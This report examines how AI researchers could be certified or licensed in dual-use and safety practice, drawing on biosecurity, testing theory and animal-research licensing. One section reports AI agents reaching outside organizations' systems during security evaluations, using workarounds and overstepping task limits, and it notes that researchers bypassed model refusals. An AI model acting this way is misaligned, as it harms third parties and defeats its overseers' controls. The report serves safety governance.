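# Certifying AI researchers in dual-use and safety practice, and whether training spreads to their peers

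## What these schemes are and what they would have to achieve

Schemes for certifying AI researchers in dual-use and safety practice teach or test individual scientists and engineers, and usually give a certificate to those who pass. Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but its results could also help someone cause serious harm. Safety practice is what a researcher does to keep an experiment or a release from causing harm, such as isolating a test from outside networks or giving a new model to a few users first. Supporters often also hope for peer spread, in which colleagues who never took the course change their own practice because they work with someone who did.

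Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of whether training spreads from AI researchers to their peers. Most of the relevant evidence comes from biosecurity, research integrity, medicine and software engineering, and it only partly applies to AI.

### The 2022 drug-discovery experiment

The organizers of a Swiss conference on new technologies and the treaties against chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses machine learning to search for new medicines, to give a talk on how AI for drug discovery could be misused. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the company's scientists prepared by taking software that normally avoids toxic molecules and changing it to favor them. Within hours they had 40,000 candidate molecules that their models scored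 as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published an account of the episode in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as a warning to their field.

Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a therapeutic tool, but did not show that any particular structure was toxic. Some readers, including von Csefalvay (2022) in *A different shade of grey*, thought the alarm was overdone.

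What the scientists wrote about themselves matters more for the question of training than the molecules do. They had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins and were vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and poisons, but because they worked on computers, they assumed those concerns applied to other people. "We are not trained to consider it," they wrote of misuse, adding that machine learning research does not require such training. They had meant no harm and broken no rules. They came to the question years into their work, because a conference happened to raise it, and a course might have done so earlier.

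Once the authors saw the problem, they took some care over it, and the publication is a fair example of safety practice at that stage. According to Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the Swiss laboratory behind the conference reviewed the paper before the authors submitted it. The authors left out details of the method, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. Ekins still asks in his closing slide whether it should have happened at all.

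The paper's recommendations include more ethical training for science students, especially in computing, controlled access to models, and a hotline for reporting suspicious work. Ekins later added training for scientists in companies. Sam Weiss Evans drew a different lesson from the same case in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). Evans argues that scientists are "neither trained nor rewarded" for attending to the social consequences of their work, so better education will not fix the problem unless funding, peer review and the measures of a productive career change too. Evans wants training from high school onward, but objects to relying on it alone. That objection seems sound, because a researcher may learn from a course when to stop and ask, and then lose a publication by stopping.

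Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) warns that people sometimes use "dual use" as a moral accusation, which silences discussion, and argues that several actors share the responsibility. A personal certificate could easily make this worse if an employer or funder treats the certified researcher as the one who should have noticed the risk.

### Why the idea came from the life sciences

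AI researchers borrowed much of their vocabulary for dual use from biology. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a paper on machine learning in chemistry, adapts its name for the problem from the biologists' phrase "dual use research of concern". Biology also has a longer history of teaching scientists about misuse. The National Research Council's *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011) traces that history through laboratory biosafety, which international and US manuals codified in the early 1980s, and through courses in responsible research conduct, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of certain training grants in 1989. A US government advisory board on biosecurity later recommended "mandatory education" about dual-use issues for life scientists. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The “What if?” of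 Dual-Use Research Awareness*, persuading scientists to add dual use to their existing worries proved far harder than anyone had imagined.

So AI inherited more an ambition than a working system. The National Research Council reports that researchers sampled 142 life-science degree courses at 57 European universities and found three with a module devoted to biosecurity. All three modules were optional.

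The case for borrowing anyway is that biology has experience sorting dangerous work from ordinary work. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues that this experience can guide the evaluation of models trained on biological data. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that because AI is hard to govern, protective measures have to come early in the research process, when individual researchers make the decisions. A journal editorial, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity*, points out that many proposed safeguards ultimately depend on a person who can recognize a plausible but wrong output when the stakes are high.

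Biosafety instruction carries over badly to AI in one respect, because it is tied to a physical workplace. Biologists who handle dangerous pathogens work in places with physical rules and receive biosafety instruction as part of working there. The National Research Council found the biosafety community the most engaged with dual-use questions, largely because of what its members handle. Much AI research needs only a computer and an account, so researchers can begin without anyone having to explain the rules to them. In that setting, it is unsurprising that the drug-discovery scientists believed security concerns did not apply to virtual work.

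### Certificates, licenses and train-the-trainer schemes

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as an attestation that a product, process, person or organization meets specified criteria. When a person is certified, some body sets the criteria, an assessor checks the applicant against them, and employers, funders or journals learn the result. The definition covers both compulsory and voluntary programs. It is clearer to use "certificate" only for voluntary programs, where people can legally work without one, and "license" where the law requires permission to do the work.

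A license binds everyone who wants to do the work, including people who disagree with the requirement, while a certificate binds only those who apply for it. A public authority enforces a license. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, but lacking one matters only if others, such as employers or journals, ask for it.

A train-the-trainer scheme teaches people to teach others, so that it can reach more people than it trains directly. Only the trainers have obligations under it, and those are limited to what they promised to do after their training. Organizers can combine it with certification or licensing, for example by certifying the trainers or by requiring people to take a course from them to get a license.

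Cihon and colleagues draw on management research to describe two ways certificates can fail. In symbol-substance decoupling, holders do not meet the criteria. For example, a researcher might get a certificate by clicking through an online module, yet be unable to recognize a misuse risk. In means-ends decoupling, holders meet the criteria, but this does not bring about the intended result. A researcher who legitimately passes an exam on the definition of dual use may still release a dangerous tool because the exam did not cover releases.

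The same paper rates independent certification of individuals low on both counts, below independent certification of organizations or of AI systems. Methods in safety and fairness change quickly, so a certificate goes out of date, and moral character is hard to test. The ratings are judgments by Cihon and colleagues, and those for individuals rest on two courses. Queen's University in Canada had announced a two-day executive program that had not yet run. Finland's public course *Elements of AI* gave a certificate to anyone who completed 90% of the exercises and scored at least half marks on them. Neither course was designed to prepare researchers for dual-use work, so the low rating applies more to short general courses than to a demanding, specialized one. The paper does recommend ethics training for AI developers as a criterion likely to stay useful as the technology changes.

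### Who must hold a credential today

Some AI researchers in the United Kingdom need a personal credential. The British government's guidance *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* requires certain foreign students and researchers to obtain a certificate before they start work in sensitive fields, and *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* lists artificial intelligence among those fields. This requirement makes the certificate a license in effect, despite its name.

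The license is narrow, however. Nationals of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan and every European Union member state, are exempt, as is anyone with indefinite leave to remain in the UK. The scheme applies only to institutions licensed to sponsor foreign students, so it excludes companies that employ researchers but sponsor no students. It covers research degrees in AI but not taught master's degrees.

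It also has a different aim, which is to keep sensitive knowledge out of foreign weapons programs. Officials look at an applicant's past studies, publications, employers, referees and funding, together with a statement of the planned research. They do not ask whether the applicant can isolate an experiment or judge whether a release is safe, so an applicant could pass or fail regardless of how careful they are about safety.

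Several recent AI laws place duties on companies and AI systems rather than on individual researchers. New York's RAISE Act, as first enacted in December 2025, required large developers to keep a written safety protocol, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). A developer counted as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, sets requirements for systems and their providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including design requirements for high-risk AI systems*. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects employees who report AI risks but does not require them to hold any qualification, according to Greenberg Traurig's summary (2025). Another country's laws or a laboratory's internal rules may still require one, and there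 are proposals to license AI engineers.

Little voluntary training is available. *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes two-day workshops that UNODA and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute have run since 2023 for graduate students in AI and related subjects. Students assess risks and play attackers and defenders in invented scenarios. The 2024 workshops in Tallinn and Lisbon had 18 participants each. Those who complete a workshop receive a certificate of participation, which does not attest to any particular skill. In 2025 the two organizations published a handbook that teachers can use in their own courses. This is a step toward reaching people through others, but it falls well short of training the teachers.

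### What makes a practice a norm

Habits have to become norms to pass between colleagues. A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow partly because they believe their colleagues follow it and expect it of them. Someone can believe that colleagues approve of a practice without believing that they follow it, or the reverse.

Suppose everyone in a research group privately approves of checking code for misuse before release but believes that hardly anyone does it. Each person then has a reason to skip the check, and each skipped check confirms the belief. A trained researcher could help by checking code where others can see it. Now suppose another group isolates its experiments because the shared software does so by default. Members see the practice everywhere, but they might not object if a newcomer switched it off. Here a trained researcher could help by saying aloud that isolation matters.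 In either group, good practice has to be noticed to change what members think their colleagues do or approve of.

Scientists can support codes of conduct and training on dual-use research without changing their own behavior. The National Research Council summarizes a survey of American life scientists that was sent to 10,000 members of a scientific association, about a fifth of whom replied. Of those, 82% agreed that professional societies should develop codes of conduct and 68% supported more teaching on dual-use research, but only 55% thought institutions should make training mandatory, and 15% had changed their own behavior because of dual-use concerns.

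Only 16% thought their own research had dual-use potential, so most respondents may have seen nothing to change, and this is not necessarily hypocrisy. They may have been wrong, given what the drug-discovery scientists had believed about their own work. Because the response rate was low, the figures describe only those who replied, not life scientists in general. The questions also covered only people's own views and conduct, so the answers cannot show what respondents believed about their colleagues, and a norm depends on those beliefs. When asked about training, 86% wanted the head of a laboratory to take the main responsibility for training its staff, which bears on how practice might pass between people.

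### From one trained researcher to a changed field

For training to spread, several things must happen in order. The researcher must learn the material, change how they work, and then teach the new practice or follow it where colleagues can see. Some colleagues must then change how they work too. Finally, the change must last after the program's funding ends and the people who took the course leave.

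The losses at each step compound. Suppose 100 researchers take a course and 60% of those who reach each step succeed at it. (The 60% is invented, and real rates would differ from step to step.) Sixty learn the material, 36 change their practice, about 22 pass it on or show it to others, and about 13 have at least one colleague who changes. If the change lasts in 60% of those cases, about 8 of the original 100 have had a durable effect on someone else. No single step looks like a failure, and a program that measured only learning would report that most participants had learned what it taught.

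Because the rates multiply, a scheme gains most by improving its weakest step. If the rate is 90% at three of the first four steps and 10% at the other, 7 researchers in 100 get through all four. Raising the weak step to 60% brings that to 44, whereas perfecting all three strong ones brings it only to 10. A more rigorous exam mainly protects the first step, so it will do little for a scheme whose graduates learn a great deal but return to laboratories where nobody sees or copies what they do.

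The calculation must also include gains, because one researcher can influence several colleagues. If each of the 13 brings along three, 39 people who never took the course have changed their practice. Each newly converted colleague must then convert at least one more on average for the practice to keep spreading without further courses. Under the same invented rates, 60% of them would show the practice and 60% of those would persuade somebody, so 36% would pass it on. Each of these would have to win over about three people to keep the number of new converts from shrinking.

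## Deciding what to certify and testing for it

A certificate needs criteria that an assessor can apply to a particular person. "Conduct research responsibly" is too vague, because two assessors could watch the same researcher and disagree whether she had done it. "Before running the first experiment, write down how someone could misuse the result" is easier to judge, because an assessor can check for a document with an early enough date. To make a norm observable, a certifier has to specify an action, when it must happen and what record it leaves.

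The table lists five practices that fit this description. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as running commands on a computer.

| Practice | What the researcher does | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Assess misuse before starting | Writes down who could misuse the result, how likely that is and how bad it would be, then decides whether to go ahead | An assessment dated before the first experiment |
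| Isolate experiments with agents | Confirms what the agent can reach, sets limits and watches the run | The configuration, the result of the check and the monitoring log |
| Withhold or stage hazardous detail | Decides what to release, to whom and when | A release plan with reasons, including the harm that remains possible |
| Disclose vulnerabilities | Tells whoever maintains the software or model before publishing | Dated correspondence |
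| Report incidents | Stops the run, keeps the evidence and tells those affected | A report with times and recipients |

Researchers can assess the risk of misuse with a method from risk management, which Righetti and Boulanin (2026) set out for robotics in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* The researcher asks what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Likelihood depends partly on how finished the work is, since a theoretical paper takes more effort to misuse than a tested software package, and partly on who can access it. The researcher then accepts the risk, avoids it by pausing or not publishing, reduces it, or passes it on by alerting colleagues or a government.

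Certifiers also have to decide how much precaution a project needs. Righetti and Boulanin illustrate one common tool, a grid that multiplies likelihood by severity, each rated from 1 to 3. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose a stricter rule for research on AI systems that deceive people. They rate a project on five dimensions, including severity, reversibility and the number of people affected, and the worst rating sets the overall level. The lowest of their four levels requires ordinary documentation. The second adds access controls, the third requires researchers to develop ways of detecting the deception while they develop the deception itself, and the highest adds outside security audits and a duty to notify regulators.

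The two methods can give very different ratings. A project with unlikely but very severe consequences scores 3 out of 9 on the grid, but it would score at or near the top of the scale that Starace and colleagues propose, because their scale doesn't include likelihood. An exam has to specify which method candidates should use, or its examiners will mark the same answer differently.

### Why experiment setup belongs on the list

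In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. Anthropic had meant the models to attack invented targets in a closed environment. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm running the environment meant that they had it without either company knowing. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, which it began doing only after its rival OpenAI had disclosed an escape of its own. The earliest incident, in April, went undetected for roughly three months, as a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out.

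The missing precautions were fairly ordinary. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live or reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In a follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for a workaround. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. An examiner can watch a candidate do each of these things.

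Better setup would not have prevented every incident of that summer. Anthropic also blames the models, which were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task and explained away signs that their targets were real. Anthropic says METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has agreed to investigate. The OpenAI models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act outside their task.

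It is also unclear how much one certified person could have done at Anthropic, since the mistake arose between two organizations that each had reason to think the environment was sealed. A researcher trained to test that assumption might have caught the mistake. The firm, Irregular, later traced its customers' disclosures to a single issue in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, so one good check could have prevented problems at more than one laboratory. The same commentary argues that every evaluation should leave a record of what configuration ran and who approved it. Such a record would help investigators and give certifiers better evidence of a candidate's habits than her own account.

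Incident reporting is on the list because somebody has to notice and admit a failure before others can learn from it. In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these range from preparation and detection to reporting. The agencies ask operators to share near-misses as well as actual incidents, and to confirm that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. An exam could reasonably test candidates on a near-miss, because that is when people are most tempted to say nothing.

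### What researchers already do

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) provides a baseline for one field of AI research with obvious potential for misuse. It audited 54 papers on AI agents that security researchers build to break into computer systems and find weaknesses. It scored each paper on eleven points, mostly from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research, and the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Thirty-one papers (57%) acknowledged that the work could be misused. Eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as disclosing a vulnerability, restricting access to the agent or giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. Counting general security advice as well raises the figure to about a third.

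The researchers took more care to protect their own laboratories. Forty-nine papers (91%) described some measure to keep the agent from doing damage during the experiment. Only 18 described more than one, so most reported the kind of single defense that failed at Anthropic. In nine papers, researchers got around a model's built-in refusals, and none of the nine reported telling the company that made the model. Happe and Cito trace this habit to two early, much-cited papers, one of them their own.

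The audit covers only what the papers report, and some authors may have done more. For example, 23 papers did not say whether their code was available, and their authors may have withheld it for safety. Happe and Cito calculate the most favorable case, which assumes that all of those authors did so, that general advice counts as a countermeasure, and that anyone who protected the laboratory had also recognized the potential for misuse. The gap is then much smaller, with 52 papers showing recognition and 38 showing action, but these assumptions are very generous.

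A survey of researchers in natural language generation, the field that builds software to write text, is weaker evidence. Van Miltenburg (2025) sent the survey, reported in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, to a mailing list of 400 to 500 people in October 2024 and received 23 replies. Respondents named many harms, from mass disinformation and scams to the loss of creative jobs, but only seven said some topics in the field were ethically or legally out of bounds. Two did not see the point of being asked, and one compared the question to asking about the dangers of a hammer or a kitchen sink. People who care about ethics were probably more likely to reply, so the survey cannot show how common awareness of these harms is. The replies do suggest that researchers can easily list harms and still see few of them as a reason to stop.

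A lack of awareness therefore does not seem to be the main problem, at least in research on hacking agents. Of the 31 papers that recognized misuse, seven (23%) reported a concrete countermeasure. If all 54 papers had recognized misuse and reported countermeasures at the same rate, about 12 would have reported one. If all 31 papers that recognized misuse had reported one, the total would be 32, counting one paper that did so without mentioning misuse. Even the estimate of 12 may be too high, because it assumes that recognizing misuse leads researchers to act. The rate was 4% among papers that did not recognize misuse, compared with 23% among those that did, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

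This will not hold in every field. The scientists in the drug-discovery experiment had not thought about misuse, whereas someone who builds a hacking agent can hardly avoid thinking about it. A course for chemists or roboticists may have to begin by teaching them to recognize how their work could be misused, but an exam that tested only this would pass many researchers who recognize the risk and do nothing about it.

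The security conferences may already be making this mistake. All six now reserve the right to reject papers that don't meet their ethics rules, and USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy require an ethics section in every paper. Happe and Cito predict that authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harms without preventing any. They would rather ask authors which concrete steps prevent the harm and how much harm the authors accept.

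### Openness and withholding

People who agree on the five practices can still disagree about how a good researcher carries out each one, most sharply over publication. One suggestion in Van Miltenburg's survey is to open-source as much as possible so that others can examine the work critically, but an examiner who favors secrecy might mark that answer wrong.

Publishing code lets other scientists check it, build on it and use it to prepare defenses. Righetti and Boulanin credit open publication with much of the progress in robotics and think that closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging. But anyone can use a released tool, and its authors cannot take it back. A hacking agent also becomes more capable whenever its user connects it to a better language model. Only two of the 54 papers in the audit acknowledged that this increases the potential for abuse, while 21 had released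 their code publicly.

Most of the tools in the audit automated well-known attacks. Releasing such a tool reveals little about technique but may still save an attacker a lot of work. Whether that outweighs the benefit to defenders depends on how many attackers and defenders would use the tool, which researchers usually have to guess.

In the audit, 70% of the papers that released code or prompts recognized misuse, compared with 44% of those that did not. They also more often offered some countermeasure, counting general advice (41% against 26%). Examiners should therefore not treat withholding as a sign of care, since giving marks for keeping code private would reward some authors who had never considered misuse.

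Researchers also have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can leave out the most hazardous details, as the drug-discovery paper does. They can release a tool in stages and watch for misuse, give access only to people who accept certain terms, or publish a less capable version. A drawback of controlled access, which Happe and Cito mention, is that somebody has to decide who may use the tool, and those left out may have a fair complaint.

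The best way to examine this is probably to have candidates compare several of these options for a given project, choose one and say what harm could still result. Examiners can then mark the reasoning and accept more than one choice. They should fail a choice outright only if a panel that includes both supporters and critics of openness agrees that it is wrong.

Certifiers also need a definition of dual use narrow enough for one exam to cover. Van Miltenburg counts any unintended consequence of research that harms people's lives as dual use, and the respondents listed the electricity use of large models and the neglect of minority languages. These are real concerns, but a test that covered them all could give only a few minutes to each. Limiting the exam to serious harm from misuse or accidents leaves time to test that subject properly.

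### Building the test

Test designers usually begin with a task analysis, a study of what people in a job do. They interview or observe practitioners, list their tasks, and ask how often each task comes up and how much damage a mistake can cause. For a researcher who tests agents, checking that the environment is isolated would rank near the top, because it happens before every run and a mistake can hurt outsiders. Deciding whether to alert a government might come up only once in a career but still deserve a question because the stakes are high.

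The guidance that followed the 2026 incidents is useful source material for a task analysis, but it mostly reflects the problems of organizations that test the most powerful models. A three-person university group with a rented server has different tasks. For instance, if it has nobody to monitor a run overnight, the right practice might be to run nothing overnight.

Once designers have the tasks, they can test each one in several ways. For isolation, examiners could test knowledge by asking what a sandbox is (a sealed computing environment for running untrusted programs). They could also present a scenario in which a partner says the sandbox has no internet connection, and ask what the candidate would do before the first run. In a performance test, they would give the candidate a harmless practice environment in which they had left a connection open, and ask whether it is safe to begin.

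Knowledge questions are cheap, a computer can mark them, and a one-hour test can cover many topics, but they mainly measure whether someone knows the terminology. Scenario questions come closer to measuring judgment, but candidates soon learn what examiners want to hear, and anyone who has taken a course will write that she would check the connection. Bluffing is harder in the practice environment, where the candidate has to find the open connection. But performance tests like this cost more, and they cover so few tasks that luck has a larger effect on the score.

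Scenario and performance tests are also hard to mark reliably. In the illustrative risk grid in Righetti and Boulanin, for example, the key classes a score of 3 as low risk, but two cells label the same score medium. A careful candidate could use either label and lose a mark. Before the exam counts, two examiners should independently mark a sample of answers and compare their results, so that the designers can find and remove such ambiguities.

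A sensible exam would use knowledge questions to cover a broad range of topics and performance tests only for tasks where a mistake could hurt people outside the laboratory.

### Setting the pass mark

Many courses use a round number as their pass mark, such as the 50% required by the Finnish course *Elements of AI*. A round number means little by itself, because scoring half the marks on an easy test may show less competence than scoring a third on a hard one. The Angoff method, which the American testing specialist William Angoff described in 1971, bases the pass mark on the difficulty of the questions. A panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, who is only just competent enough to deserve the certificate. For each question, each expert estimates the probability that this person would answer correctly. The organizers average the estimates for each question, then add up the averages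 to get the pass mark.

Suppose three experts judge a test of five tasks worth one point each. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify which projects need a misuse assessment | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Find the open connection in a practice environment | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Write clear limits for an agent | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
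| Choose a release plan and justify it | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Decide whom to tell about a near-miss | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **Total** | **3.50** | **3.60** | **3.40** | **3.50** |

The borderline candidate would score 3.5 points on average, so the pass mark is 70%. Nobody can score exactly 3.5 on a test this short, so the organizers would have to choose a pass mark of 3 or 4. With 50 questions of the same average difficulty, the pass mark would be 35, and rounding would hardly matter.

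A total score also lets candidates make up for one failure with success elsewhere. In the example, someone could score four out of five and still miss the open connection, the mistake that let models reach outside companies. Organizers can prevent this by choosing certain tasks that every candidate must pass. Each such task makes it more likely that a competent person will fail because of a single lapse, so there should be few of them, and candidates should be able to retake them.

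The method depends on the experts, who may find it hard to picture a borderline candidate and often expect too much of one. Organizers commonly show them how real candidates did on each question and let them revise their estimates. In AI safety, the experts also have no settled standard to judge by. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes best practice as something AISI still hopes to help establish, and which could later inform formal standards. The first pass marks will therefore reflect the panel's opinions, and a scheme should publish the panelists' names and estimates so that others can object.

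### How many certificates go to the wrong people

Even a well-made test will pass some people who aren't competent and fail some who are. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, 600 of them are competent, and 90% of the competent people pass along with 20% of the rest. Then 540 competent people and 80 others receive certificates, so about 13% of the 620 certificates are undeserved. The other 60 competent people fail. These rates are invented too, but the same calculation works for any test.

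An employer who picks at random has a 60% chance of getting someone competent from among all candidates, and an 87% chance from among certificate holders. That improvement is worthwhile, but it would not justify letting a holder run dangerous experiments unchecked.

The proportion of undeserved certificates also depends on who applies. If only 200 of the 1,000 applicants were competent, the same test would certify 180 of them and 160 of the others, so 47% of the certificates would be undeserved. This could easily happen if a certifier advertised to beginners, or if employers began to ask for the certificate and people with no interest in the subject applied. A certifier therefore cannot rely only on a test's accuracy in a trial with experienced volunteers.

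Raising the pass mark reduces undeserved certificates but fails more competent candidates. If 75% of competent candidates and 5% of the others passed, the original 1,000 candidates would receive 470 certificates, of which only 4% would be undeserved. But the number of competent candidates turned away would rise from 60 to 150. A voluntary scheme with a higher pass mark might lose the researchers its organizers most want, since they can legally work without a certificate.

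Retakes have the opposite effect. If everyone who failed retook the test and passed at the same rates, another 54 competent people and 64 who are not competent would receive certificates. The proportion of undeserved certificates would rise from 13% to about 20%. The real figure may be lower because some candidates will have learned something between attempts. But a scheme that allows unlimited attempts on the same kind of questions will eventually certify almost anyone who keeps trying. A waiting period and new tasks at each sitting would help.

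### Keeping the certificate connected to practice

Symbol-substance decoupling occurs when certificate holders do not meet the criteria, and one source of it is awarding certificates to people who have not earned them. Cihon and colleagues draw several remedies from research on certification. The certifier should assess holders repeatedly, and independent assessors should gather their own evidence instead of relying on what applicants submit. Failure should have consequences for applicants, or people will apply without trying to meet the criteria. But the assessment should not be so burdensome that good candidates stay away. For AI researchers, an assessor could read a candidate's recent papers, choose a few experiments and ask for their records.

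There is some evidence that well-designed certification schemes can work. Studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices and that companies with those practices performed better environmentally. These findings are correlations, and they concern companies, which have managers and auditors to maintain a practice. An individual researcher who changes jobs may lose the tools and colleagues that made good practice possible.

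In means-ends decoupling, certificate holders meet the criteria, but the intended result does not follow. Cihon and colleagues describe three design mistakes that cause this, and each has a likely counterpart in certifying AI researchers. Uniform criteria ignore local circumstances. For example, a flat ban on internet access would ignore that some tests need it. Narrow criteria can move a problem somewhere else. If a certificate rewarded withholding code, authors might withhold it and consider their duty done. Happe and Cito found no other concrete countermeasure in the audited papers that released nothing. Rigid criteria can prevent a researcher from using a better solution that nobody had thought of when the rules were written.

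The remedies for the two kinds of decoupling conflict. Precise criteria are easy to check, so fewer people hold the certificate without meeting them, but a researcher can satisfy a precise rule with a correctly dated but empty document. Criteria that call for judgment are closer to the scheme's purpose but harder to assess fairly. A mixture is probably best, with precise rules for matters such as verifying isolation, where checking is easy and nearly everyone agrees, and reasoned answers for matters such as publication.

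Certificates also go out of date. Somebody certified in June 2026 would have studied for an exam that covered little of what testers and developers were doing or recommending by November. In the tests that went wrong, Anthropic's instructions had told models that they had no internet access. By the end of August, Anthropic was asking testers to stop telling models this. By October, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommended that developers train their most advanced models with no live internet access.

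Changes in practice can leave more certificate holders below the criteria than errors in the exam do. In the earlier example, 540 of the 620 holders were competent. If a fifth of those still up to date fell behind each year, 432 would still meet the criteria after one year and about 346 after two. By then 44% of all holders would not meet them, compared with 13% on the day of the exam. Unless practice changes much more slowly than this, a certificate without an expiry date will soon be very weak evidence of its holder's competence.

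Cihon and colleagues suggest that an expert body should review the criteria periodically, and that a program should end automatically if nobody updates them. They also point to the continuing education that some lawyers must complete. A scheme for AI researchers could make certificates expire after a year or two and send holders a short exercise whenever the list of practices changes. Some of the content, such as the habit of testing whether an environment is really sealed, should stay useful after the tools have changed.

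### Online tests that a language model can pass

Many certificates come from online courses that end with an unsupervised multiple-choice test. Current language models can very likely pass most of these tests, since the answers are in published guidance. These models can already help with harder judgments too. Happe and Cito had two models score all 54 papers against their list of ethical criteria to check their own scoring, and then reviewed every disagreement themselves.

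Suppose, in the earlier example, that half of the 400 candidates who are not competent use a model that gives them a 95% chance of passing, while everyone else takes the test honestly. Undeserved certificates would rise from 80 to 230, or from 13% to 30% of all certificates. If all 1,000 candidates used the model, 950 would pass and 40% of the certificates would be undeserved. Because 40% of all candidates are not competent, an employer would learn nothing about a candidate's competence from a pass.

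Such a test still has some uses. Learners who want to know what they have misunderstood can use it to find out. An employer can show that it told its researchers the rules, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance later. Before paying for a supervised exam, a certifier can screen out people who have not looked at the material at all. These uses require only a record of completion, which should not have the same name as a certificate of competence.

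A total ban on language models would make the supervised exam less realistic, because researchers use them at work. For most tasks it would be better to allow them but still require the candidate to find something out, such as whether a particular environment is sealed. An examiner can then spend ten minutes asking what the candidate did and why, or asking about a project of her own. This format takes far more staff time than an online test, and it shows only that she can do the right thing while an examiner watches, not whether she does so afterwards.

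## Which licenses from other sciences would work for AI research

A license would bind researchers whether or not they had taken an exam, and they could lose it by breaking the rules. With an exam alone, a researcher can pass and then cut corners, and a colleague who never takes it can keep working. Scientists who use animals, dangerous pathogens or radioactive materials already need some kind of permission, and many who study people need training and prior approval.

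The licensing system for radioactive materials would probably suit the largest AI companies best. Researchers who work with freely downloadable models are much harder to license, and the rules for research on people come closest to fitting them.

### Animal research

Britain requires separate licenses for the person, the project and the place where an animal experiment happens. The Home Office's *Guidance for training and continuous professional development* (2024) sets out what the person must do. Applicants first pass courses on the law, ethics, and the biology, care and humane killing of the species they will use, plus further courses if they will perform surgery. Once licensed, they work under supervision until their institution judges that they can work alone. The institution must review their competence at least every five years. Researchers who move to another institution should expect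 to be assessed again there.

The Animals in Science Regulation Unit, part of the Home Office, issues the licenses and audits institutions. It can respond to a breach with advice, a letter of reprimand, compulsory retraining, suspension or, in the most serious cases, revocation. It can also refer a case for prosecution, which can end in prison. In 2024, when there were 13,311 active personal licenses, the unit confirmed 146 breaches and responded to 110 of them with advice alone. Its breakdown of that year's sanctions lists 36 letters of reprimand and two formal notices, but no revocations.

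Institutions themselves reported 101 of the 146 breaches. Another 36 emerged from the reports that project license holders must submit when an experiment exceeds its limits. Audits uncovered only four, but the possibility of an audit may lead institutions to report breaches that an auditor could find. The mild penalties may also encourage reporting, because people can admit a breach without expecting to lose their careers.

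The unit is fairly small, with about 34 full-time staff for 134 licensed institutions at the end of 2024. It aims to cover its costs from fees, which came to £329 a year for a personal license. A regulator for a few thousand AI researchers would not need to be very large, although it would probably have to pay its inspectors more.

Other European countries follow a looser version. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) requires staff to have training before they design or carry out procedures, care for animals or kill them. Each member state publishes its own minimum requirements for training and competence and sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A country can comply without issuing personal licenses. Governments could similarly agree on a minimum standard for AI researchers without creating an international licensing body.

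### Access to dangerous pathogens

The United States restricts dangerous microbes and toxins called select agents, including anthrax, smallpox and ricin. A laboratory must register before it can hold any of them, and each person with access needs separate approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* defines access broadly enough to include someone who could open the freezer but never does. She submits her details, the FBI checks her records, and the health or agriculture department can then approve her for up to three years.

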